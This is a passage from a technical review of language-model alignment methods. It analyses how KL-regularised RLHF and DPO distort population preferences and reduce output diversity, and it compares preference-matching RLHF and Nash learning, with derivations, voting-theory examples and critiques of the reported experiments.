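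where p(y) is the share of people who prefer y. For Population 1 with the 80-20 reference, α = 1 and β = 0.1 give A 63%, close to the target.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public set of human comparisons, kept β at 0.1, and varied the entropy weight α from 0.1, which is ordinary DPO, to 1.1. They then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. As α rose, the responses grew steadily further apart in meaning and contradicted one another more, according to an automated measure of similarity and a language model acting as judge. A third measure, the variety of content, changed less and fell at the highest values of α. Because only α varied, the results are fairly strong evidence that it controls at least some kinds of diversity. They do not show that the responses appeared in the right proportions, because the experiment had no population to compare them with.

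Response quality also fell at high α, and Slocum and colleagues got their best results somewhere between ordinary DPO and α = 1, the setting that should give proportional output according to their theory. They suggest that noisy labels may be the reason, since exaggerating the majority corrects some of the labelers' disagreement if much of it is random error. Their mathematics tests fit this explanation. A policy that concentrates on its best guess did better on easy and medium problems, but the more varied policy beat DPO by 10% on the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts at each.

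### Collapse beyond the optimum

A common explanation for lost diversity is that the usual KL divergence is *mode-seeking*. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it penalises a model only where the model puts probability, so the model can settle on one likely kind of answer and ignore the rest. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reply in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this applies to models too simple to represent the target distribution. They argue that a flexible model can reach the target under either direction of the divergence, but that the target itself usually has a single peak. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward one about 10⁴³ times as likely in the target at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common.

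They also consider tasks in which every correct answer earns the same reward, as in mathematics with automatic checking. The ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers then stays the same as in the reference model, at every β. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for any valid answer. With an ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs, across several values of β, ended up producing only one of the two numbers. That number was usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

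The theory doesn't predict this result, though GX-Chen and colleagues present it as support. Equal rewards should have preserved the initial ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, the runs collapsed well beyond the optimum. Something in the training process must have added to the collapse. One possible cause is chance. If a batch of samples happens to contain more 1s, training reinforces 1s, and the next batch contains still more.

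*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a different mechanism, for models that can't represent the target exactly. Such a model tends to put some probability on wrong answers when it spreads over many correct ones, and less when it repeats one answer that is certainly correct. A small β penalizes any probability on wrong answers heavily, so training favours repetition even though the ideal target is diverse. The paper calls this a qualitative prediction, and the effect probably matters less for a choice between two digits than for long proofs or essays.

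In a more realistic test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. The results were mixed:

| Measure of diversity | Before training | After GRPO | After RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of word sequences | 0.413 | 0.497 | 0.514 |
| Variety of meaning | 0.220 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Number of distinct kinds of answer | 4.01 | 3.96 | 3.88 |

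Variety of meaning fell by about an eighth, variety of wording rose, and the number of distinct answers changed by less than the margin of error. The result is far from the near-certainty that the formula gives for small β, possibly because developers stop training long before the optimum.

As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards so that all responses above a quality threshold become equally likely. This raised the number of distinct answers to as much as 4.62. But it would not match preferences, because in Population 1 it would produce each response half the time if both passed the threshold.

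### How much diversity models lose, and at which stage

Finished models show larger losses when asked for a random choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts where the model should pick each option equally often. More than 94% of calls returned the same option, and on some prompts the leading option was over a million times as likely as the alternative. The paper traces the failure to post-training aimed at following instructions. This training includes more than the step with the KL penalty, so the result does not show how much the penalty contributed.

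Studies that compare the stages of training disagree about which stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates written examples, preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40 to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark produced answers with only one meaning. This doesn't necessarily show a harmful loss of diversity, because TruthfulQA asks factual questions that people often get wrong, and a model that always answers correctly also produces only one meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Karouzos and colleagues in which the largest loss came from supervised fine-tuning in some model families and from DPO in others. It also reports that models can be more varied than the people they are supposed to imitate, depending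 on the model and the data set.

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward and no KL penalty, so where it causes the largest loss, that loss must come from something else, most likely the training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* mentions that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern, with a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model.

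### A taste for familiar text

The loss of diversity can also start in the preference data, before any training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that labelers systematically favour familiar text, which they call *typicality bias*. They report this bias in existing preference data sets and consider it a central cause of mode collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes the bias more specifically, as a tendency to prefer responses to which the base model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. More data would not remove the bias, since even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it.

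The penalty makes such a bias much worse, because the reference model and the score both favor familiar text. Suppose two responses are equally good, the reference model gives the more familiar one 80% of the time and the other 20%, and labelers choose the familiar one 53.5% of the time. So slight a preference could easily go unnoticed in the data, but with β = 0.1, the trained policy gives the familiar response 94% of the time.

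As with flattering falsehoods, a preference-matching policy would reproduce the labelers' bias without amplifying it, and give the familiar response 53.5% of the time.

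## Replacing the penalty with an entropy term: preference matching RLHF

The KL penalty distorts a population's proportions because it weights responses by the reference model's probabilities and because a small β exaggerates the majority. To avoid both problems, Xiao, Li and colleagues kept the reward model, replaced the KL penalty with an unknown function R of the policy's own probabilities, and solved for the R that makes the optimal policy equal to the softmax of the scores. They found that R is −log π, up to terms that don't change the optimal policy. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, and they call training with it *preference matching RLHF*.

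### Solving for the regulariser

Suppose a prompt has k possible responses with scores r_i, and the policy gives them probabilities π_i. Training should maximise

Σ π_i (r_i + R(π_i)), subject to Σ π_i = 1.

R is the *regulariser*, the term that keeps the policy from giving the highest-scoring response every time. The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one.

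To handle the constraint, add λ(Σ π_i − 1) to the objective, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to each π_i to zero:

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) + λ = 0.

The solution should be the softmax of the scores, so r_i must equal log π_i plus a term that is the same for every response. Substituting this for r_i gives

R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + c,

where c is also the same for every response. Differentiating removes c and leaves

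πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0.

The first two terms are the second derivative of πR(π), so πR(π) is a function whose second derivative is −1/π. Integrating twice gives πR = −π log π + C1·π + C2, and therefore

R(π) = −log π + C1 + C2/π.

The constants have no effect on the optimum. Averaged over the policy, C1 stays C1, and C2/π becomes kC2 because the probabilities cancel. Only −log π matters, and its average is the entropy H(π). (With only two responses, some other regularisers also work, because the condition then relates each probability only to its complement. With three or more, this is the only form that works for every set of scores.)

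So far this shows only that the derivative vanishes at the right distribution. To see that it is the maximum, let Z = Σ exp(r_i) and let π* be the softmax of the scores, so that r_i = log π*_i + log Z. Then

E[r] + H(π) = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*).

The KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so the softmax is the unique optimum. We can represent Population 1, where 60% prefer A, with scores of 0.405 for A and 0 for B. The objective is then 0.916 for the 60-40 policy and 0.405 for always answering A, which has a higher expected reward but no entropy.

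Xiao, Li and colleagues also let R differ from one response to another, which could allow it to depend on a reference model again. This adds almost no flexibility, because C2 may then vary by response but C1 may not. The KL penalty is therefore still ruled out with any realistic reference model.

They then try to extend the method beyond the BT model to populations in which the odds of A over B are g(r_A) to g(r_B) for some other increasing function g. Their proof assumes that a score equals g⁻¹(π) plus a constant, which is true only when g is an exponential. The theorem fails for g(r) = r, where scores of 3 for A and 2 for B imply a 60-40 split, but their formula gives the regulariser −π/2, and the optimal policy always answers A. Developers who prefer a different g can avoid this by training on log g(r) instead of r, which puts the scores back on the BT scale.

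### Why the weight must be 1

*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* also adds entropy to the reward, to encourage varied behaviour, and Xiao, Li and colleagues cite versions from 2008 and 2018. In that work, developers tune the entropy weight to get the most reward in practice, whereas preference matching fixes the weight.

The entropy term's weight has the same effect as β does when the reference is even: a weight below 1 exaggerates people's odds, and a weight above 1 flattens them. For Population 1, a weight of 1 gives A the correct 60%, while a weight of 0.5 gives it 69% and a weight of 2 gives it 55%.

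As with β, this assumes that the scores are on the BT scale. Xiao, Li and colleagues subtract the average reward to make training more stable, which is harmless because it only changes C1. If developers also divide the rewards by the rewards' standard deviation, they have to divide the entropy weight by it too.

The entropy term can also be interpreted as protection against errors in the reward. If an opponent can subtract Δ(y) from the score of each response y, but must then add log Σ exp Δ(y) to the policy's expected score, the lowest total the opponent can force is E[r] + H(π). The opponent does best by subtracting most from the responses the policy gives most often, so a policy that relies on one response loses the most.

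### Why the plain method produces gibberish

Xiao, Li and colleagues first trained with the entropy term alone, and the model's output did not read like human text. They measured *perplexity*, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives each token. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if choosing among seven equally likely tokens at each step. Over 12,500 test samples, OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 2,344 with preference matching RLHF and about 7 with standard RLHF.

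The damage to Llama-2-7B looks much smaller when measured by perplexity (7.15 against 5.48), but perplexity can stay low when text is repetitive, because such text is easy to predict. In one printed sample, the model explains bird migration by giving the same sentence twice, and it later repeats "thank" over and over.

The likely cause is the number of possible responses. OPT-1.3B chooses from 50,272 tokens at each step, so there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If a million of them are sensible answers to a prompt, the other strings would have to score about 94 points lower on average for the sensible ones to receive even half of the probability under a softmax. On the BT scale, a gap of 10 points already means a win rate of 99.995%. Comparisons between fluent answers don't train a reward model to produce a gap of 94, and longer responses would need a far larger one.

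The entropy of a distribution over k responses equals log k minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution. The plain method is therefore equivalent to standard RLHF with β = 1 and a uniform reference model, the one case in which standard RLHF matches preferences. The usual reference model biases the proportions, but it also keeps the policy's output in sentences, which a uniform one does not.

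### Restricting the method to meaningful text

Their remedy is to match preferences only within a set M of meaningful responses to the prompt. Inside M, the regulariser is still −log π. Outside M, it is −log(π/ε) for some small ε, which has the same effect as lowering the score by log(1/ε). The optimum therefore gives each response a probability proportional to

- exp(r) if the response is in M
- ε · exp(r) if it is not.

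The probabilities of any two responses in M are in the right ratio, whatever M contains. As ε approaches zero, the probability of responses outside M also goes to zero, and the policy becomes the softmax over M alone. Xiao, Li and colleagues call this *conditional preference matching RLHF*.

In practice, nobody can list the meaningful responses, so the method uses the reference model to identify them. A response belongs to M if the reference model gives it a probability of at least α. For responses outside M, the method sets ε to the reference model's probability. The values of ε for the meaningless strings therefore add up to at most 1, despite the enormous number of such strings. With this choice of ε, the method is also standard RLHF with β = 1 outside M.

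The choice of α can decide whether a minority's response appears in the right proportion. Suppose the reference model gives A 80% and B 20% for Population 1. With α = 0.1, both responses are in M and the policy is 60-40. With α = 0.3, B falls outside M and the policy gives A 88%, slightly worse than the 86% from standard RLHF at β = 1. The guarantee still holds among the members of M, but A is now the only member. Minority views that the reference model rarely expresses are the most likely to be left out.

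The definition has a further problem with real text. Probabilities sum to 1, so at most ten responses can have a probability of 0.1 or more. A 100-token response that averages a probability of one half per token has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Xiao, Li and colleagues used values of α between 0.1 and 0.5, at which M would contain almost no response of ordinary length. Their method would then be nearly identical to standard RLHF, but their results clearly differ from it, so the code probably applies the threshold to each token instead of to the whole response.

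If so, the guarantee covers fewer cases than the theorem suggests. The reference model's probability still enters as a factor for every token below the threshold. At α = 0.3, at most three tokens can pass at any position, and fluent writing constantly uses words that are less predictable than that. The probabilities of two good answers would then be in the right ratio only if every token in both passed, or if the leftover factors happened to cancel. Xiao, Li and colleagues call their own criterion for natural text "somewhat arbitrary".

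### The experiments

Xiao, Li and colleagues tested the conditional method on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, both small models even in 2024. They used full-hh-rlhf, a public dataset of human preferences with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test cases. They used 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for the final training step. In that step they trained with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared the new regulariser with the usual KL penalty.

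Their main measure is the *preference matching divergence*. They generate two responses to each test prompt and calculate the probability that the trained model gives the first, given that it gives one of the two. They then calculate the same probability from the softmax of the reward model's scores. The measure is the KL divergence between these two distributions, averaged over prompts. A value of zero would mean that the trained model matches the reward model perfectly.

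The experiments used three values of α and three of β, where β divides the reward before training. The conditional method had a lower divergence than standard RLHF in all 18 comparisons. Each row of the table shows the change from standard RLHF to the conditional method, using the α with the lowest divergence.

| Model | β | Matching divergence | Response length | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
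| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 → 1.33 | 131 → 256 | 5.48 → 6.17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 → 1.46 | 115 → 253 | 4.91 → 5.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 → 1.57 | 108 → 254 | 4.82 → 5.64 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 → 0.68 | 110 → 229 | 6.81 → 7.08 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 → 0.97 | 111 → 255 | 6.71 → 7.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 → 0.89 | 89 → 241 | 6.64 → 6.78 |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, the largest in the table for each model. The others range from 13% to 26%. The OPT figure also uses β = 0.1, although the theory requires β = 1. Dividing the scores by 0.1 changes the target. In Population 1, the target would be 98.3% A, so matching it closely would not protect the minority.

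At β = 1, the standard RLHF baseline for OPT-1.3B stayed so close to its reference model that the measured divergence between the two rounded to zero. Developers normally use a much smaller β, so this baseline is closer to a model without RLHF training than to a typical RLHF model.

The gains came with a loss of text quality. At the settings in the table, perplexity rose modestly. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, it rose to 10.7 for Llama-2-7B and 20.8 for OPT-1.3B, and Xiao, Li and colleagues recommend an α between 0.3 and 0.5. Responses also became about twice as long or more, and many of the average lengths are so close to 256 that the models were probably writing until they hit a limit. The regulariser plausibly explains the extra length. Each further token lowers the objective on average under the KL penalty, whereas an entropy term raises it for every further token that isn't certain, which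 favours longer responses.

Oddly, the measured entropy fell, from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and α = 0.3. Xiao, Li and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates on responses above the threshold. But the figures are far too small to be the entropy of whole responses, so they are probably averages per token. Multiplying them by response length gives roughly 200 for the conditional method and 113 for standard RLHF. On that reading, total entropy rose because the responses were longer, even though entropy per token fell.

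Xiao, Li and colleagues report no reward scores or human ratings, so it is unclear whether people would prefer the new outputs. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell at high entropy weights in their own experiment.

### How much the matching divergence proves

Like the 2024 definition of matching, the divergence compares the policy with the reward model, not with people, so it is zero even when the policy matches the reward model exactly, mistakes included.

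The conditional method improves a very poor match, but most of the mismatch remains, and even the best result is not a close match on its own terms. In Population 1, a policy that always answers A has a divergence of 0.51 from the 60-40 target, and one that always answers B has a divergence of 0.92. The improved OPT figure of 0.68 is about what a model would get if it were nearly certain of one response in every pair while the reward model was indifferent between them. The improved Llama figure of 1.57 corresponds to being certain of a response that should have a probability of 21%, compared with 11% under standard RLHF.

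Response length could account for some of the improvement. Differences in length tend to make a model's odds between two responses extreme. If nearly all responses reach the same length limit, this source of extreme odds disappears, and the divergence can fall without the policy following preferences any better. A test that held length fixed would help separate the two explanations.

The test set is also a poor fit for the criterion. Xiao, Li and colleagues want matching only for prompts without a single correct answer, but they average the divergence over the whole test set. The sample prompts in their appendix include questions about why birds migrate and which film won the Academy Award for Best Picture in 1955.

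### Later work

The paper has since appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, according to Penn DBEI, a biostatistics department at the University of Pennsylvania. In the 2024 version, Xiao, Li and colleagues expect the method to work better on larger models because RLHF generally does, but their experiments do not test this.

They also call for a version of DPO that needs no reward model. The derivation above suggests what it would look like. At the matching optimum, r equals log π plus a constant, so developers could minimise the average of

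−log σ(log π(preferred) − log π(rejected)).

In Population 1, this is lowest at 60-40. But it would not solve the gibberish problem, because it constrains only the ratios between responses that people have compared and leaves all other strings unconstrained.

Slocum and colleagues propose a similar method that keeps a reference term with a small weight, which helps keep the policy's output close to ordinary text. They contrast it with *temperature scaling*, the usual way to make outputs more varied. When sampling, a developer raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. For a one-token reply, this can exactly undo the effect of a small β. If training with β = 0.1 and an even reference has pushed Population 1 to 98.3% A, sampling at T = 10 restores 60-40. In a long reply, the same temperature would apply to every token and make the text incoherent.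 An entropy term in training can instead spread probability over whole responses.

*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) tests whether distribution-matching methods outperform reward-maximising ones on moral reasoning. Its starting hypothesis was that such tasks need methods that seek diversity, but the distribution-matching methods were not significantly better on either benchmark or with any of the base models. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring response already gets the most reward possible, so matching a distribution could raise the score only by making training work better. The result therefore does not count against preference matching as a criterion, though it does weaken the case for distribution matching among developers who care mainly about benchmark scores.

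### What the method inherits from the reward model

If training reaches its optimum and every response is in M, the policy matches the reward model's fitted distribution. This gives a 60-40 split for Population 1. For Population 2, each response gets a probability of one third, even if the reference model strongly favours one, so the method restores the preference equivalence that the KL penalty breaks.

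For Population 3, the policy is 33% A, 38% B and 29% C, although the first-choice shares are 45%, 10% and 45%. The error is already in the scores, so better optimisation would not help.

The softmax also gives each phrasing of an answer its own share of probability, so an answer with more phrasings can get a larger total. Standard RLHF partly avoids this because the reference model divides an answer's probability among its phrasings. With β = 1, an answer's total therefore depends on how often the reference model gives that answer in any form, not on how many forms it has. Suppose that the reference model gives A's and B's answers equally often in Population 1, and that A has ten phrasings while B has one. Standard RLHF still gives B 40%, but preference matching RLHF gives it 6%. Long answers can usually be worded in more ways than short ones, so the entropy term makes them more likely even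 when people don't prefer them.

Xiao, Li and colleagues suggest combining their regulariser with several reward models to allow for people who disagree. The result would depend on whether developers average the models' scores or the policies trained on them. Suppose each of the three blocs in Population 3 has its own reward model, with a gap of 5 points between neighbouring responses in its ranking. Averaging the scores before training gives 31% A, 51% B and 19% C, because the two large blocs' scores mostly cancel out. Training a policy for each bloc and averaging the policies gives close to 45% A, 10% B and 45% C. But developers would first need to know which comparisons came from which bloc.

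## Nash learning: the equilibrium of a preference game

Preference matching RLHF is only as accurate as its scores, and no scores reproduce the win rates of Populations 2 and 3. Nash learning uses the win rates directly. Developers train a *preference model*, a network that takes two responses to a prompt and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. They then look for the policy π that does best against its worst-case opponent π′, which is the solution of max over π of min over π′ of P(π≻π′).

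### Solving the game

A policy's win rate against a mix of responses is an average of its win rates against each of them, so a single response is the hardest opponent to beat. No policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%, because an opponent can copy it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy guarantees 50%. Two players who both use such a policy are at a Nash equilibrium.

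Solving the game therefore means finding a policy that wins at least half the time against every individual response. The table shows directly calculated results for some policies in the three test populations.

| Population | Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% A, 40% B | 46% | 56% | |
| 1 | always A | 50% | 60% | |
| 2 | always A | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | one third each | 50% | 50% | 50% |
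| 3 | 45% A, 10% B, 45% C | 48% | 46% | 53% |
| 3 | always B | 55% | 50% | 55% |

In Population 1, a policy that answers A with probability a wins against A with probability 0.4 + 0.1a. This reaches 0.5 only at a = 1, so always answering A is the only solution. By the same reasoning, always answering B is the only solution in Population 3. In Population 2, every response loses to some other response, and the even mix is the only policy that no opponent beats more than half the time.

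### The same rule in voting theory

The equilibrium is Fishburn's maximal lottery. If the matrix M records margins as shares of the population, then P(A≻B) = 1/2 + M_AB/2, and averaging over two policies gives

P(π≻π′) = 1/2 + πᵀMπ′/2.

The win rate is at least 50% exactly when πᵀMπ′ ≥ 0, which is the definition of a maximal lottery. The same object is called the "von Neumann winner" in research on learning from repeated comparisons (*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, 2026).

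Known results about maximal lotteries therefore apply to Nash learning without a KL penalty. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including that a lottery that is maximal for two separate populations is also maximal for any combination of them. None of the listed properties concerns proportional output.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove the identity in a form that allows for indifference. Their payoff is P(A≻B) plus half the share of people who have no preference between A and B. Comparison data often record only which response a labeler picked. If indifferent labelers pick at random, each response gets half of their picks, and ordinary Nash learning on the recorded picks has the same solution. Labelers may instead favour whichever response they see first, so developers should randomise the order.

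Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, by asking it to choose a favourite colour from red, green and blue. They generated 2,048 comparisons for each simulated population. They trained one copy of the model with PPO on a reward model, and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a method related to Nash learning.

In the earlier colour example, the PPO copy almost always answered red, the Borda winner, and the self-play copy answered blue, the majority's first choice. In a population with a cycle like Population 2's, the self-play copy gave each colour about 33% of the time, while the PPO copy always gave green. Green has no special position in that population, so the PPO copy probably favoured it because of small random errors in the fitted scores. The experiment shows that training can find the equilibrium when there are three one-word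 answers and plenty of data.

They also removed green from the first population and found that the self-play copy still answered blue. They take this as evidence for *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that the choice between two responses does not depend on a third. But that population has a Condorcet winner, which makes the test easy. In Population 2, removing C changes the policy from answering A, B and C a third of the time each to always answering A, because two thirds of people prefer A to B. A developer who filters out C as unacceptable would therefore eliminate B as well.

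### When the policy is mixed

Always giving the same response is an equilibrium only if no other response beats it. Without ties, that response must be the Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that Nash learning produces a mixed policy exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Such a policy must contain at least three responses. If it contained only A and B, and a majority preferred A, it would win less than half the time against A, so it would not be an equilibrium.

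Every equilibrium stays inside the Smith set. If a policy sometimes gives a response from outside the set, it can be matched against a version of itself that gives only the responses inside. The two are evenly matched when the original policy draws from inside the set, but the original loses more often than it wins when it draws from outside. Its overall win rate is therefore below 50%, so it can't be an equilibrium.

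Liu and colleagues see these results as promising for minorities because Condorcet winners are rare in their random model. Each of m labelers draws a ranking of n responses from the Plackett–Luce model, with weights that stay within fixed bounds. As n grows and m stays the same, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. That is 1/√n for three labelers and 1/n for any even number. The result holds even if some labelers have arbitrary rankings, as long as a large enough majority follows the model.

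However, the cycles in this model come from small panels of labelers, not the population. In a Plackett–Luce population, the share of people who prefer i to j is exactly w_i/(w_i + w_j), where w_i is the weight of response i. This is the BT formula with r = ln w, so the population has no cycles. It has a Condorcet winner unless two responses tie for the highest weight.

In Liu and colleagues' simulations, one response has up to 1.65 times the weight of each of the others. At that weight, 62% of the population would prefer it to any given rival, so Nash learning on the population's win rates would always produce it. By a rough calculation, though, a panel of three would make it the Condorcet winner among 300 responses only about 0.2% of the time. Nash learning on a panel's votes would usually produce a mix of responses, but the mix would mostly reflect sampling error.

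Liu and colleagues argue that the small panel is realistic because the number of labelers is finite, while the number of possible responses can be infinite. They leave open what happens when both grow. A preference model that pools labels from many similar prompts should get closer to the population's win rates, which in their setting moves the equilibrium closer to a single response.

### Cycles in real comparison data

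How often Nash learning would produce mixed policies in practice depends on how often real populations' preferences have cycles with no winner above them. Public leaderboards, where people vote between two language models' answers, offer some evidence. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 was a Condorcet winner in votes from Chatbot Arena, meaning that a majority preferred it to each of the other selected models, although the votes did not satisfy stronger conditions such as a total order. Khalaf and colleagues pooled votes from LMArena and got a maximal lottery containing only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

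These votes compare models over many prompts, so averaging could hide cycles among the responses to a single prompt. Liu and colleagues cite a documented cycle in a large electorate, but one election is weak evidence of how common cycles are.

Language models' judgments contain cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a data set of preferences between long answers, includes a test of whether AI judges are consistent across three answers to the same question. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* suggests starting the preference model from a language model's judgments and refining it with human data. If the AI judge's cycles survived the refinement, they could make the policy more varied without reflecting any disagreement among people.

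None of these sources measures how often a large group's preferences among responses to one prompt form a cycle, which is the figure needed here.

### Why a mixed policy is not a proportional one

A cycle does not make the output proportional either. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and let the margin of each contest be the winner's share minus the loser's. The equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are then in the ratio

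margin of B over C : margin of C over A : margin of A over B.

A's probability depends on a contest between other responses. The equilibrium has to leave every opponent with an even game, which is a different aim from rewarding popular responses. The same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors if rock's win over scissors counts double. Rock becomes more attractive to an opponent, so the equilibrium strategy is to play paper half the time and rock only a quarter.

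The equilibrium for Population 2 is proportional because its three groups are the same size. Suppose instead that 40% rank A≻B≻C, 35% rank B≻C≻A and 25% rank C≻A≻B. A then beats B by 30 points, B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 20. The equilibrium is 50% A, 20% B and 30% C, so B appears less often than C even though more people rank B first.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* uses a similar population to argue that the equilibrium is better aligned with human diversity than RLHF is. One group prefers B to A, another prefers A to C, and a third prefers C to B. Each group is otherwise indifferent. If the first group is slightly smaller than the other two, RLHF without a penalty produces a policy that always answers A, while the equilibrium policy gives each answer with probability close to one third.

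The equilibrium is more varied in this case, but as the groups become less equal, the probabilities of B and C move in the opposite direction to their support. If the first group, which favours B, is a fraction 1/3 − ε of the population and the others are 1/3 + ε/2 each, the paper's formula gives A and B a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each and C a probability of 1/3 − ε. At ε = 0.3, 3% of the population favours B, yet the policy gives B 48% of the time, while 48% favours C, which appears 3% of the time.

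A four-response example from Liu and colleagues has an even stranger consequence. All four responses are in the Smith set, but the only equilibrium gives A, B and C one third each and D nothing. A population of three equal groups, with these rankings, has exactly the win rates in the example:

- D≻A≻B≻C
- B≻C≻D≻A
- C≻A≻B≻D

The policy never produces D, which one third of people rank first, and it produces A a third of the time, although nobody ranks A first.

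The equilibrium can also change abruptly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the equilibrium in its example changes smoothly with group sizes, but this holds only while the cycle lasts. Khalaf and colleagues describe a population of English and Spanish speakers judging three models. Among English speakers, 80% prefer model 1 to model 2, 1 to 3, and 2 to 3. Spanish speakers have the same preferences, except that 80% prefer 3 to 1. With 51% English speakers, the maximal lottery always picks model 1. With 49%, it picks models 1 and 3 about 49.5% of the time each and model 2 about 1%.

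Khalaf and colleagues propose *robust lotteries*, which maximise the win rate in the worst-served group. On the LMArena votes, split by language, the robust lottery spread the probability over four models. But robust lotteries are not proportional, because they ignore the sizes of the groups. If the groups are the two camps in Population 1, the robust lottery is 50-50, and would still be 50-50 if the camps split 90 to 10.

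A training run that stops near the Nash equilibrium could settle on a few responses, even when many are available. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) proves that, for a given accuracy, the number of candidates needed to approximate a maximal lottery does not grow with the number of candidates in the election. This weakens Liu and colleagues' hope that a large Smith set would let Nash learning preserve preferences for every response. They base that hope on some random models in which the Smith set almost always contains every response.

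### Training and measured diversity

A preference model has a clear advantage over a reward model because the win rate between two responses, unlike a fitted score, doesn't depend on which other responses they are compared with in the data. In Population 2, comparing one pair more often than the others skews the reward model's fitted distribution, but with enough data on each pair, the equilibrium stays at one third for each response.

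The preference model must be flexible enough to represent a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) created artificial cycles by comparing each pair of responses on a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. A preference model with only two dimensions failed to learn them.

Finding the equilibrium is also harder than maximising a score, because the best reply changes as the policy changes. In Population 2, the best reply to a policy that mostly answers A is C. Once the policy mostly answers C, the best reply is B, and then A again. Many standard methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium. The latest policy could still give mostly one response, and keeping every past version of a large model to average them takes a lot of storage.

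*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* introduces an algorithm called Nash-MD to solve this problem. It adds a KL penalty with weight β, which brings back some of the reference model's influence, and trains against a blend of the current policy and the reference:

π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ),

where η is the step size. The next policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y≻π_mix)).

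Responses that do well against the blend become more likely. The paper proves that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, with a KL divergence of at most 8/(β²(T+1)) after T steps. This guarantee is weak for small penalties. At β = 0.01, the bound takes about 80,000 steps to fall to 1.

The proof assumes that training can set each response's probability separately, which is impossible in a language model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies policies with a more realistic set of parameters. It proves that a simple form of self-play converges, but finds that it may be unstable and proposes a stabilised version.

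Most experiments measure quality, not diversity. The DeepMind paper trained models to summarise text and used PaLM 2 Large as the judge, which preferred the best Nash-MD model to an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time. The paper does not claim that Nash learning is superior, because the two approaches relied on different learned models and the settings were not optimised. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the game to more than two players and reports gains on tests of instruction-following, preference alignment and reasoning. It concludes that the method better captures heterogeneous preferences, but higher benchmark scores don't show how often the model gives the answer a minority prefers.

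The colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues measured the output distribution, and it matched the theory. The experiment had only three possible answers, so it can't show whether Nash learning would preserve several substantive positions in longer replies.

### Results on the three criteria

Nash learning fails preference matching in almost every population where the criterion applies. The criterion requires a BT-embeddable population, where the response with the highest score beats every other response. The equilibrium gives that response probability 1, but preference matching requires giving every response some probability. Nash learning can match only when all the scores are equal, because every policy is then an equilibrium, including the uniform policy that matches.

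Preference equivalence holds whenever the equilibrium is unique, because a unique equilibrium satisfies anonymity and neutrality.

Ties can break preference equivalence. If half of a population prefers A and half prefers B, always answering A is an equilibrium, although the two responses are interchangeable. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) states more generally that any response that no rival beats is an equilibrium strategy by itself. Developers could restore preference equivalence by choosing the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which treats interchangeable responses equally. There is always exactly one such equilibrium, because the average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium.

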